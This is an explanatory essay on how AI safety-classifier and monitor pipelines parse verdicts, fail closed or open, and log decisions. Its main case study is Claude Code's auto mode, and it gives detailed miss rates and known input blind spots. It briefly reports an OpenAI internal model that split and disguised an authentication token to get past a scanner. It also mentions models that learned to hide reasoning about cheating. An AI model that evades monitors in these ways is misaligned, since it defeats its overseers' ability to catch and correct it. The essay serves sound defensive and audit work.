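# Logging and Auditability in AI Monitoring and Safety Classifier Pipelines

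## How a monitoring pipeline reaches a decision, and what it can lose on the way

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Agents can delete files, send data and change shared systems without a person approving each step, so developers use monitors to watch them. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's activity and judges whether it is acceptable. A monitor that returns a score or one of a few fixed labels, often before an action runs, is called a safety classifier. Ordinary code prepares the monitor's input, interprets its output, carries out the decision and writes a log. The pipeline is auditable if someone can later establish from its records what the monitor received, what it returned and why the system then acted as it did. Each step in the pipeline can discard information that person would need.

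### One action, from transcript to log entry

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code base. The agent lists the branches on the remote server, builds a pattern to match them and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes this case, adapted from its incident log. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves actions in the user's place. The classifier should block the deletion because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the local copies.

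By the time the delete command appears, the agent already has a transcript, a step-by-step record of the run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transcript is built. The program that runs the agent starts a list of messages with the standing instructions and the user's request. It passes the list to the model, executes whatever tool call comes back, appends the result and repeats until the task ends. The full list typically holds the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the intermediate reasoning and the visible text. The channel and a verbosity setting determine how much of this the user sees, so a saved copy of the visible conversation may lack parts of the run.

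Code then cuts the transcript down to the raw input, the exact text that goes to the monitor. Auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and tool results because hostile instructions enter through them. In the branch case, the classifier would get the request and the commands, but not the list of branches that the server returned. Anthropic accepts that if an agent wants to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. Someone reading the whole transcript afterwards could tell the difference, and might conclude that the monitor overlooked plain evidence unless the record also holds the raw input.

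The monitor's raw output is text. In auto mode, the classifier first gives a single yes or no. Only if that flags the action does the classifier run again and reason at length before deciding. The system needs only the final label, so the reasoning is easy to discard, but the label and the reasoning do not always agree. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), three judge models read the full answers of other models that had to say whether code was vulnerable. For most models, the judges nearly always agreed with the stated verdict line. For a version of the open model gpt-oss-20b with its refusals removed, they agreed on only 63% to 66% of samples. That model was taking a test, but the same mismatch could occur in a monitor.

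A parser then turns the judge's raw output into a verdict. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the parser strips formatting marks, takes the first span between curly braces, reads it as JSON (a common format for structured data) and maps variant field names onto the expected ones. If that fails, the code looks for any of the allowed labels in the text. If the output is still unreadable, or the call to the judge never succeeded, the code labels the case "unknown" and counts it as a safety failure. The label therefore doesn't distinguish a network outage from a long answer in the wrong format. It also doesn't show that the software may have retried a dropped connection several times before giving up.

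Last, a rule turns the verdict into an action, and the system writes its log entry. When there is no verdict, the rule needs a default. According to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, finisky's third-party reading of the product's code, a malformed answer, an API error, a timeout and an interruption by the user all lead to a block with the same stated reason, "Unparseable - blocking for safety". An engineer who later reads that line can tell that the default applied, but not which of the four events caused it. In the legal simulations of *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), when the judge's answer was malformed, the research code recorded an error instead of a verdict and moved on to the next item. A monitor that guards a live action can't skip it this way, because the action must either run or not.

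### Parse failures and misparses

A *parse failure* is a raw output from which the parser cannot extract a verdict. A *misparse* is a raw output from which the parser extracts a verdict the monitor did not give. When a check gives no usable verdict, a pipeline can *fail closed* by blocking or flagging the action or text, or *fail open* by letting it through. The outputs below are made-up examples from a monitor instructed to answer SAFE or UNSAFE.

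| Term | Raw output | What the parser extracts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | "I would check with the user first." | Nothing | Applies its default, whatever that is |
| Misparse | "UNSAFE" | SAFE, because the code searches for that string first | Runs the action |
| Fail closed | "The command deletes shared" (the answer hit the length limit) | Nothing | Blocks the action |
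| Fail open | An empty string | Nothing | Runs the action |

When the parser can't extract a verdict from the monitor's output, the code applies the default and can also count the failure, raise an alarm or query the monitor again. A misparse, in which the parser extracts the wrong verdict, triggers none of these responses. The parser reports success, the decision rule runs as designed, and the log entry looks like any other. Failing closed doesn't protect against misparses, because the default applies only when a verdict is missing.

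The misparse in the table occurred in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), which tested whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects and used a larger model to grade the replies. The first graded run returned 190 answers as CORRECT, none as INCORRECT, 10 as RETRACTED and none as UNCLEAR, giving a model of 1.5 billion parameters 100% initial accuracy on a trivia test. Aamir and Bin Adil knew these totals were impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. The parser had searched for CORRECT first and found it inside the word INCORRECT. After fixing the parser, they regraded the stored transcripts, at roughly 1,000 judge calls per model, without regenerating the conversations. A bug that misread a few answers in a hundred, rather than erasing a whole category, would have left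 believable totals.

*Context Over Content* (2026) guards against the same error by matching UNSAFE before SAFE. Its parser has four stages and stops at the first that succeeds: a keyword search on the verdict line, a search for common phrasings such as "not safe", a threshold on any numeric score, and a second model that reads the raw text. The paper reports that the parser handled all 18,240 judgments. That figure rules out parse failures but not misparses, and it may even hide some, since each added fallback can turn an odd answer into a verdict instead of a parse failure. In the order described, a verdict line that read "not safe" would match SAFE in the keyword search, so the parser would never reach the search for that phrase.

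Parse failures can be common. The available figures come from research in which models grade other models, so the rates may not carry over to monitors on live agents, though both work in much the same way. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts could not be parsed, against almost none of another's. The paper attributes this to a fault in generation. In its main experiment, with a fixed output schema constraining the form of the answer, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) sorts unreadable scores by cause: some judges gave the score in words, some gave a range or a number off the scale, and some ran out of space before giving a score. Each cause needs a different fix, and a log that records only "error" doesn't show which one. A schema also doesn't prevent every failure. *Evaluating Non-English Developer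 Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judge answers that were valid JSON but contained nothing useful, and notes that these are harder to detect than parse failures.

How a pipeline handles unparseable verdicts can change its conclusion. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) compares modes of a system that answers questions about medicines. Judges' verdicts were unparseable for 47% to 50% of answers in the "graph" mode and for 30% to 35% in the "linear" mode. Graph ranks best if those items are dropped, but linear ranks best if each is counted as a "No", which is the evaluator's version of failing closed. The paper could publish both rankings because its data kept "unparseable" distinct from "No". Checking how verdicts were parsed requires keeping the raw outputs as well. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, re-parsed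 every raw answer from 486,620 grading calls and found that fewer than 0.01% had needed the more tolerant backup parser.

### Before the action or after it

Auto mode's classifier has to answer before the action runs, which is partly why it is fast and reads trimmed input. A known weakness of gating single actions is that each step of a harmful sequence can look acceptable alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions but failed because a scanner detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rebuilt the token while the program ran, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. OpenAI later added a monitor that reads the entire run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue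 if the alarm was false. This monitor falls between gating single actions and reviewing a run after it ends.

Review after an action has more time and more material to examine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the process fails closed. The system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

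A delayed review can query the monitor again after a parse failure, whereas a gate may not have time to. However, the harm may already have occurred before the review, which can cover only stored data. If the review fails open, an unreadable answer produces no alert, so the failure looks the same as having nothing to report.

### Debugging logs and audit trails

Most of the records described so far exist to help engineers fix software. An engineer can tolerate gaps, may overwrite old files and usually knows which version of the code was running. An outside investigator does not know which version was running and has some reason to doubt the people who hold the files. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one in which later changes to an entry can be detected)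 that links technical events to the people who approved them. They also want it to be structured and searchable, with defined access for outside oversight, and they observe that the usual tools for tracking experiments serve developers' needs rather than governance.

Their examples concern whole systems. A bank, for instance, must find out which version of a chatbot advised a customer and who released it. For a monitor, the records must also cover smaller details, such as which prompt, parser and default were in force when the system allowed a particular command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* recommends something similar, a separate policy layer that makes each authorization and records it with the policy version and the relevant inputs, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account. Products are only partly built this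 way. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code added the reasons for auto-mode denials to the transcript, which means that earlier versions left them out. Its exported telemetry also redacts the model's response text unless the operator has chosen to log it.

The usual argument for keeping less detailed records is cost. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a large deployment, and that firms should record more detail where the risk is higher. Their argument seems right for full transcripts, but it is a weaker reason to discard the monitor's raw output, which is a single token in the first stage of auto mode.

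### Fail-safe defaults and compromise recording

The distinction between a safe default and a good record is old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, which requires a system to deny access unless specific conditions permit it. Failing closed applies this principle to a check that has returned no answer. The paper argues that a faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing, which is safe "since it will be quickly detected", whereas one that looks for grounds to refuse tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A parser's misreading of UNSAFE as SAFE may also go unnoticed, even in a system that blocks on every error.

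Compromise recording is the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder took it from analysts of physical security and kept it separate from their eight design principles, warning that it applies only imperfectly to computers. They give the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but wrecks the cabinet, and the next legitimate user notices. Computers seldom suffer such visible damage, and a clever attacker can undo internal records of tampering.

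A pipeline can have an excellent default and almost no record of its failures, because the two take different kinds of work. The default is a line or two of code in the decision path, and a developer can test it by breaking the classifier and checking that the action stops. Recording failures requires storage, rules on retention and access, and protection against editing. The pipeline still runs without these records, so people notice they are missing only when they try to find out what happened.

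Agents also weaken Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for trusting refusals, which was that a person who is wrongly locked out complains. In auto mode the denial goes back to the agent, which looks for another route, and auto mode stops the agent and turns to a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. A parser that occasionally blocks a harmless command could therefore go on doing so for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of one team's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. That may be right, but the count would also rise if the classifier's answers became unreadable, and only the recorded reason for each denial could show which had happened.

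## A proposal for what agent logs should contain

A rise in auto mode's denials can have several causes, a kind of problem familiar to accident investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the kinds of causes of incidents, meaning events in which using an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. It then identifies which data would help confirm or exclude each one. This approach comes from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an individual's error back to the organisation's practices.

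### Causes and the evidence for them

*System factors* are properties of the agent that stay the same across uses: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding. Scaffolding is the ordinary code around the model, which assembles prompts and passes calls to tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as a vague request or a web page with hostile instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in what the agent did with its inputs. The agent may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly or carry out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for observable behaviour and don't claim that agents think as people do.

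One incident can involve all three. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to catch either the hostile input or the outgoing data was a system factor. The model may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway, but the public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the change logs for the defences. They had only public information, so the case shows that information was missing but not that fuller logs would have supplied it.

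User prompts and content fetched from outside help to test contextual factors, while scaffolding logs and change histories help to test system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions are relevant to all three classes of cause, as are timestamps and identifiers. Ezell and colleagues therefore advise developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period, for the model and every other component, including filters and parsing code. For a parser, that means keeping the monitor's raw output as well as the verdict.

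*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends that tests of agents record the grader's input, rubric and decision in the same log as the agent's submission.

### Reasoning traces and rejected plans

In May 2026, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Ezell and colleagues also ask for reasoning traces, but the Singapore principle is more specific about their contents. The traces should show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected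 and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The principle's list of what to log doesn't mention filters or parsers, so a developer could follow it closely and still be unable to explain a block.

Rejected plans could be useful evidence. If the agent in the branch example considered asking the user which branches to delete and decided against it, a reader of the log would learn more about the failure from that decision than from the delete command. However, the log can include a rejected plan only if the model wrote it down, and Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning behind an action. They also cite research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it.

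*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails, deliberately leaves out raw reasoning. It records the agent's intent as a tool name with arguments, and the result as the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) keeps the agent's account but checks it. Three independent programs capture the tool traffic, shell commands and file changes, and a separate process scores how well the agent's account matches this record. The second approach seems better for investigating incidents, since a mismatch between the account and the captured actions is informative. Logging the monitor's reasoning is simpler, because any reasoning it writes out is already part of its raw output.

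### A record of one monitored action

The invented record below is for the command to delete remote branches. In this version, the monitor runs out of space before it reaches a verdict.

| Field | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Session 81, agent step 14, monitor call 14-m, tool call 14-t | Which action did the monitor check, and did the tool then run? |
| Timestamps | Sent 10:42:07, answered 10:42:19 | What else happened or changed around that time? |
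| Exact input | The full text sent, with the user's request and the agent's commands | What could the monitor see? |
| Prompt version | 8 | Which instructions did the monitor have? |
| Model | Name requested, and dated snapshot that answered | Which model gave this answer? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, limit of 32 tokens | How random, and how long, could the answer be? |
| Attempts | First timed out, second returned text | Did earlier calls fail or give other answers? |
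| Exact output | "The user asked for a general clean-up of old branches. The agent now proposes to delete every remote branch that matches a pattern, which" | What did the monitor return? |
| Stop reason | Token limit | Did the monitor finish? |
| Parser version | 3 | Which code read the answer? |
| Parsed verdict | None | What did that code extract? |
| Default | Fired: no verdict, output truncated | Did the monitor decide, or did a rule decide in its place? |
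| Action taken | Blocked | What did the system do? |

The stop reason is easy to omit because the API returns it outside the text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including a natural end, the token limit, a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once) and a refusal. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so code that checks only for errors will miss it. The model can also end naturally and return an empty response. When a response arrives in pieces, the opening event has an empty stop reason and a later event supplies the value.

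Other providers use other names for a refusal. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) match each provider's term and also keep the original string. They classify every call to a judge model as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and store the raw text of malformed outputs. On one medical literature task, one judge refused a quarter of the items and another refused none, given identical prompts. They warn that software that treats refusals as parse failures would report a formatting problem that doesn't exist.

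Each retry needs its own entry because it may use a different model or different settings from the first attempt. Anthropic suggests sending a refused request to another of its models, in which case the model that answers isn't the one the developer configured. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responds. In its examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Settings can also differ from the configuration. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which minimises randomness, except for one model that rejected an explicit temperature and ran at the provider's default. Their call records show the exception.

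Prompt versions matter because small changes in wording can change verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, and by about 6 points when they answered yes or no on a factual claim, which is closer to what a safety classifier does. These figures account for how often each judge disagreed with itself on identical prompts.

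Parsers differ at least as much. The parser in *LeanReviewBench* (2026) accepts a plain-text answer only if the whole response is one of two permitted words, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. It never infers a label from an explanation. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six methods in turn, the last of which takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" occurs last in the text. If a judge wrote "This looks correct, though a stricter reader might call it incorrect," the second parser would record INCORRECT, while one built like the first would record a failure. If a log contains "INCORRECT" but not the parser version, a reader can't tell whether the judge gave that verdict or the parser inferred it.

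The field that records whether a default was applied should also record why. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* kept the label "unknown" separate from real failures in its data. It could therefore report that the label never occurred in 72,620 judged outputs, so counting unknowns as failures had no effect on the results.

Identifiers link the monitor's record to the agent's and the tool's. *Agent Flight Recorder* extends these links across agents by storing the identity of the agent that requested a task, the authority behind the request, and a reference to the event in that agent's log. A single long text file in time order is no substitute for these links. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the strongest model tested found the fault in only 11% of 148 expert-annotated traces, although the traces contained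 the reasoning, tool calls, retries and state changes. Models have probably improved at this since 2025, but the paper's advice to mark steps, retries and outcomes explicitly would help human readers too.

### Objections to keeping the text

Common tools collect most of these fields but not the most important ones. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the stop reason, the model that answered and the sampling settings. Recording the input and output messages is optional, and the standard allows software to truncate them and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. It also defines fields for an evaluator's label and score. A team that accepts the defaults could therefore record labels and settings without the text needed to check the labels.

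As a compromise, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes storing hashes of a tool call's parameters and outputs instead of the content itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Anyone who later obtains the text can check it against the hash, and the log holds less private data. The proposed log also records which version of the policy authorised each call, which is useful for monitors. But if only the hash is kept, nobody can later run a new parser on the original text. Hashing also protects little when the text is a one-word verdict, because anyone can hash the few possible answers and find the match. It makes more sense for large tool outputs full of customer data than for the monitor's output.

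### The verdict as a derived field

A derived field is one that a program computes from other fields. If *y* is the monitor's raw output and *P* is the parser at version *k*, the verdict is

*v* = *P*ₖ(*y*).

The decision rule then takes *v*, or the lack of it, and chooses the action. Many outputs produce the same verdict, so *v* doesn't determine *y*. "UNSAFE", a paragraph that ends in UNSAFE and a harmless answer that the parser misread can all become "block". Someone with *y* and the parser can always recompute *v*, and can also compute what a corrected parser would have returned. Some evaluation software already supports this process, called rescoring, and Aamir and Bin Adil used it to repair their misread grades.

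The log should keep the original verdict, because it explains why the system acted as it did. If a corrected parser later reads an answer as "allow", overwriting the old value would leave a blocked action beside a verdict that permitted it. The new verdict should go in a separate entry with its own parser version. The pipeline should also write the raw output to storage before it calls the parser. Otherwise, the answers engineers most need to see, those that crash the parser, may never reach the log.

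### Diagnosing a sudden rise in blocks

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day and normally blocks about 200, but on Tuesday it blocks 900. For each blocked action, the log records the time, the proposed action and the word "block".

With this log, an engineer can plot blocks by hour and compare the curve with the release calendar. A jump at ten o'clock, just after a release, suggests that the release caused it. If the release contained both a new prompt and a new parser, the engineer can't tell from the log which one was responsible. The log also can't rule out a change on the provider's side at about the same time. If the blocked commands look harmless, the monitor or its parser is more likely to be at fault. The commands won't show which part failed, and all of the causes below produce the same log entry, "block".

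| Cause | What the full record shows |
|---|---|
| Agents attempt riskier actions | More parsed "block" verdicts, with different commands in the inputs and no change of version |
| The provider replaces the model | The name of the model that answered changes when the rise begins |
| Developers change the monitor's prompt | The prompt version changes, and the outputs differ in content or form |
| Developers change the parser | The parser version changes, and the old parser gives other verdicts on the same outputs |
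| Answers run out of space | The default fires, with the token limit or a full context window as the stop reason |
| The monitor refuses to answer | The default fires, with a refusal as the stop reason |
| The service fails | The default fires after several attempts, with error codes and no output |

With the full record, the engineer first separates verdicts from defaults. On Tuesday, 170 blocks came from a parsed verdict and 730 from the default, compared with about 160 and 40 on an ordinary day. The verdicts therefore give little sign that agents have become more dangerous. The engineer then groups the 730 default blocks by stop reason and error code. Forty are timeouts, the usual number, and 690 reached the token limit.

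The raw outputs explain the rest. Like the answer about the branches, they restate the request and break off before any verdict. Version 8 of the prompt, released that morning, tells the monitor to give its reasoning before its verdict, but nobody raised the 32-token limit. Allowing longer answers or asking for the verdict first would fix this. The engineer can also use the stored inputs to send the 690 actions to the monitor again with a higher limit, and see how many it would have blocked if it had reached a verdict.

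Something similar caused the parse failures in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The judge's answers exceeded a limit of 4,096 tokens and were cut off before the verdict, which came at the end. Explanations on that task usually take a few hundred tokens, so the paper suspects that the judge was repeating itself, and attributes this to an unusually small reasoning allowance. In the main experiment, the code aborted if more than 1% of verdicts in a run failed to parse. A live monitor could trigger an alarm at the same threshold, but only if its log separates parse failures from real blocks.

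The diagnosis would have been harder if the extra blocks had come from parsed verdicts. The engineer would first run the old parser over the stored outputs to rule out a misparse. If it gave the same verdicts, the remaining possible causes would be the prompt, the model and the agents. If two of these had changed on the same day, even the full record would not show which one caused the extra blocks. To separate their effects, the engineer would have to send the same stored inputs to each combination of prompt and model. That is possible only if the exact inputs were kept and the old model is still available.

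### Running the monitor again

Rescoring is repeatable because the same parser gives the same result on the same text, but running the monitor again can produce a different verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* submitted identical comparisons to four judge models ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Two runs on the same item gave different verdicts between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending mostly on the judge. The variation was concentrated in close calls. For the main judge, on items where the verdict ever changed, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. The paper suggests rounding differences when servers process requests in batches as a likely cause, but it didn't test for causes.

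The judges chose the better of two answers, which probably produces more close calls than deciding whether a command is safe. The result still limits what an investigator can infer from a second run. If the monitor blocked an action in March and allows the same input in June, the March record isn't necessarily false, since the case may have been borderline. Several runs would be more informative than one. Totals are more dependable than single verdicts. For the main judge, the variation mostly averaged out, and the overall winners were the same in all ten runs.

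Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the model version, temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices) so that investigators can reconstruct incidents. Rerunning a model with the same settings reduces differences in its output but doesn't eliminate them. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The route to the model can also matter. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had one model repeat its coherence ratings on identical prompts, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time through the provider's API and 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that didn't disclose its settings. A provider may also withdraw the model, as happened to an older version of Gemini Pro during the work on *Pinned and Still Unstable*. After that, the stored output is the only evidence of what the monitor would have returned.

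## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that blocks when its answer cannot be read

Auto mode, the source of the branch example, shows how a widely available product handles a monitor's unreadable answers. Anthropic released it on March 24, 2026, according to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

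Anthropic built auto mode because people had largely stopped reading permission prompts. Users accepted 93% of prompts when Anthropic described the design, and 97% by August. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### What reaches the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches. It also allows edits inside the project directory because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes elsewhere on the machine and the launch of subagents (agents that take on part of the task). On entering auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any user rules that effectively allow arbitrary code to run, because they would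 let the potentially most damaging commands skip the check. An action approved by a rule has no verdict because the classifier never checked it, and a log should distinguish it from an action whose check failed.

Before limiting the classifier's input to user messages and tool calls, Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent more chances to present its actions favourably. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

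The classifier's input has changed since then. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now also receives the project's file of standing instructions and no longer receives read-only lookups. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. An investigator who relied on the original description could therefore be wrong about what the classifier received.

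Some blocks occur because the classifier's input is incomplete. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier by default blocks a forced deletion of a whole directory if the command names the target only through a variable whose value came from earlier output. The classifier never received that output, so it can't check the target. The block clears once the agent writes out the full path. Such a block is a verdict that the evidence is insufficient, which is different from a block caused by an answer the parser couldn't read.

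### A fast answer and a slower one

The fast stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the reasoning stage receives the same input with a different final instruction. The provider can therefore reuse most of the processing from the fast stage, which keeps the extra cost down.

Both stages apply the same criteria. The classifier checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. Anthropic made the last step strict, so "Can we fix this?", for example, counts as a question, not an instruction.

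Each denial includes an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. The limits are 3 consecutive denials and 20 in a session, and any allowed action resets the first count but not the second. In the original design, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An unattended run can therefore have far more than 20 denials, and nobody will know why unless the log records a reason for each.

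### Test results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
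| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the real tool calls were harmless, the fast stage wrongly flagged about 850, and the reasoning stage cleared about 810 of them. The reasoning stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic accepted these misses because a classifier that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be hard to work with.

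The 17% is the most realistic figure for misses but the least precise. It represents 9 misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the shared history. The label "allow" alone would not have revealed this pattern.

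Later tests compared the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People also grew less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

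Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, separately tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

All these tests count a dangerous action as caught if the system blocked it. Anthropic's published results don't separate blocks that followed a verdict from blocks that followed a failure to obtain one.

### When there is no readable answer

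Two unofficial readings of the client code describe how Claude Code handles the classifier's answer. According to Claude Code Internals' *YOLO Classifier*, the classifier must begin its answer with a short tag containing yes or no. The fast stage may use up to 64 tokens and the reasoning stage up to 4,096. If the parser can't read the fast answer, the action goes to the reasoning stage. If it can't read that answer either, Claude Code blocks the action. Claude Code also blocks the action by default after an API error, though Anthropic can change a remote setting so that it asks the user instead.

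finisky describes the same two stages, with a single stated reason for every failure. The two readings appear to rely on the same code, so their agreement adds little.

Anthropic's own documentation is better evidence, and it confirms that auto mode blocks an action when it cannot parse the classifier's response. The *Error reference* lists this message for that case: "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". The newer Chinese edition, *错误参考*, separates several other failures, so finisky's single reason doesn't describe current versions. The table combines this edition with Anthropic's description of permission modes.

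| What happened | What Claude Code does | What the user or agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier judged the action unsafe | Blocks it | The user gets a notification and an entry under "Recently denied" |
| The parser couldn't read the answer | Blocks it | A message that auto mode could not evaluate the action, with no notification or "Recently denied" entry |
| The classifier's model was unavailable | Doesn't approve it; the agent can retry | A message with the type of failure, if known, such as a timeout |
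| A separate safety check refused the classifier's request | Blocks it, without counting it towards the limits of 3 and 20 | A message that earlier conversation content caused the refusal, not the action |
| The conversation was too long for the classifier | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if no user is present | A message about the context window |
| Anthropic's server ran the check but returned no verdict | Blocks it, and stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row | A message with the type of failure, if known |

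Several of these distinctions are recent. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.225 a refused classifier request produced the same denial message as a real block and counted towards the limits. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token could make every classifier request fail, and auto mode then denied every action it checked until the token was refreshed. In a count of denials, this failure would have looked like a sudden rise in dangerous behaviour.

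These entries show that the product has blocked actions without a judgement, but not how often the classifier's answers are unreadable, and Anthropic gives no rate. Anthropic advises users to retry because the next attempt usually succeeds, which suggests that most such failures are intermittent. A lack of user complaints would be weak evidence that these failures are rare, since an unreadable answer triggers no notification and the agent often continues with a different approach.

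### How missing verdicts distort the figures

Two invented examples show how much the missing parse-failure rate could matter. In the first, 0.5% of the answers for 10,000 harmless actions fail to parse, which causes 50 blocks. Adding the 40 false positives from Anthropic's test brings the total to 90 harmless actions blocked, 56% of them without any judgement. An engineer who responded by loosening the block rules would make the system less safe and leave most of the needless blocks in place.

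The two-stage design probably makes this less severe. If an unreadable fast answer only sends the action to the reasoning stage, Claude Code blocks the action for this reason only when the reasoning stage's answer is also unreadable. That stage handled about 850 of the 10,000 actions, so a 0.5% failure rate would cause about 4 blocks. Causing 50 would require a failure rate of about 6%, which is high but well below the 24% in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

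The second example concerns the 52 overeager actions, of which the pipeline blocked 43 (83%). Suppose 6 of those blocks were really parse failures. The classifier would then have identified only 37 of the 52 actions as dangerous, a recall of 71%.

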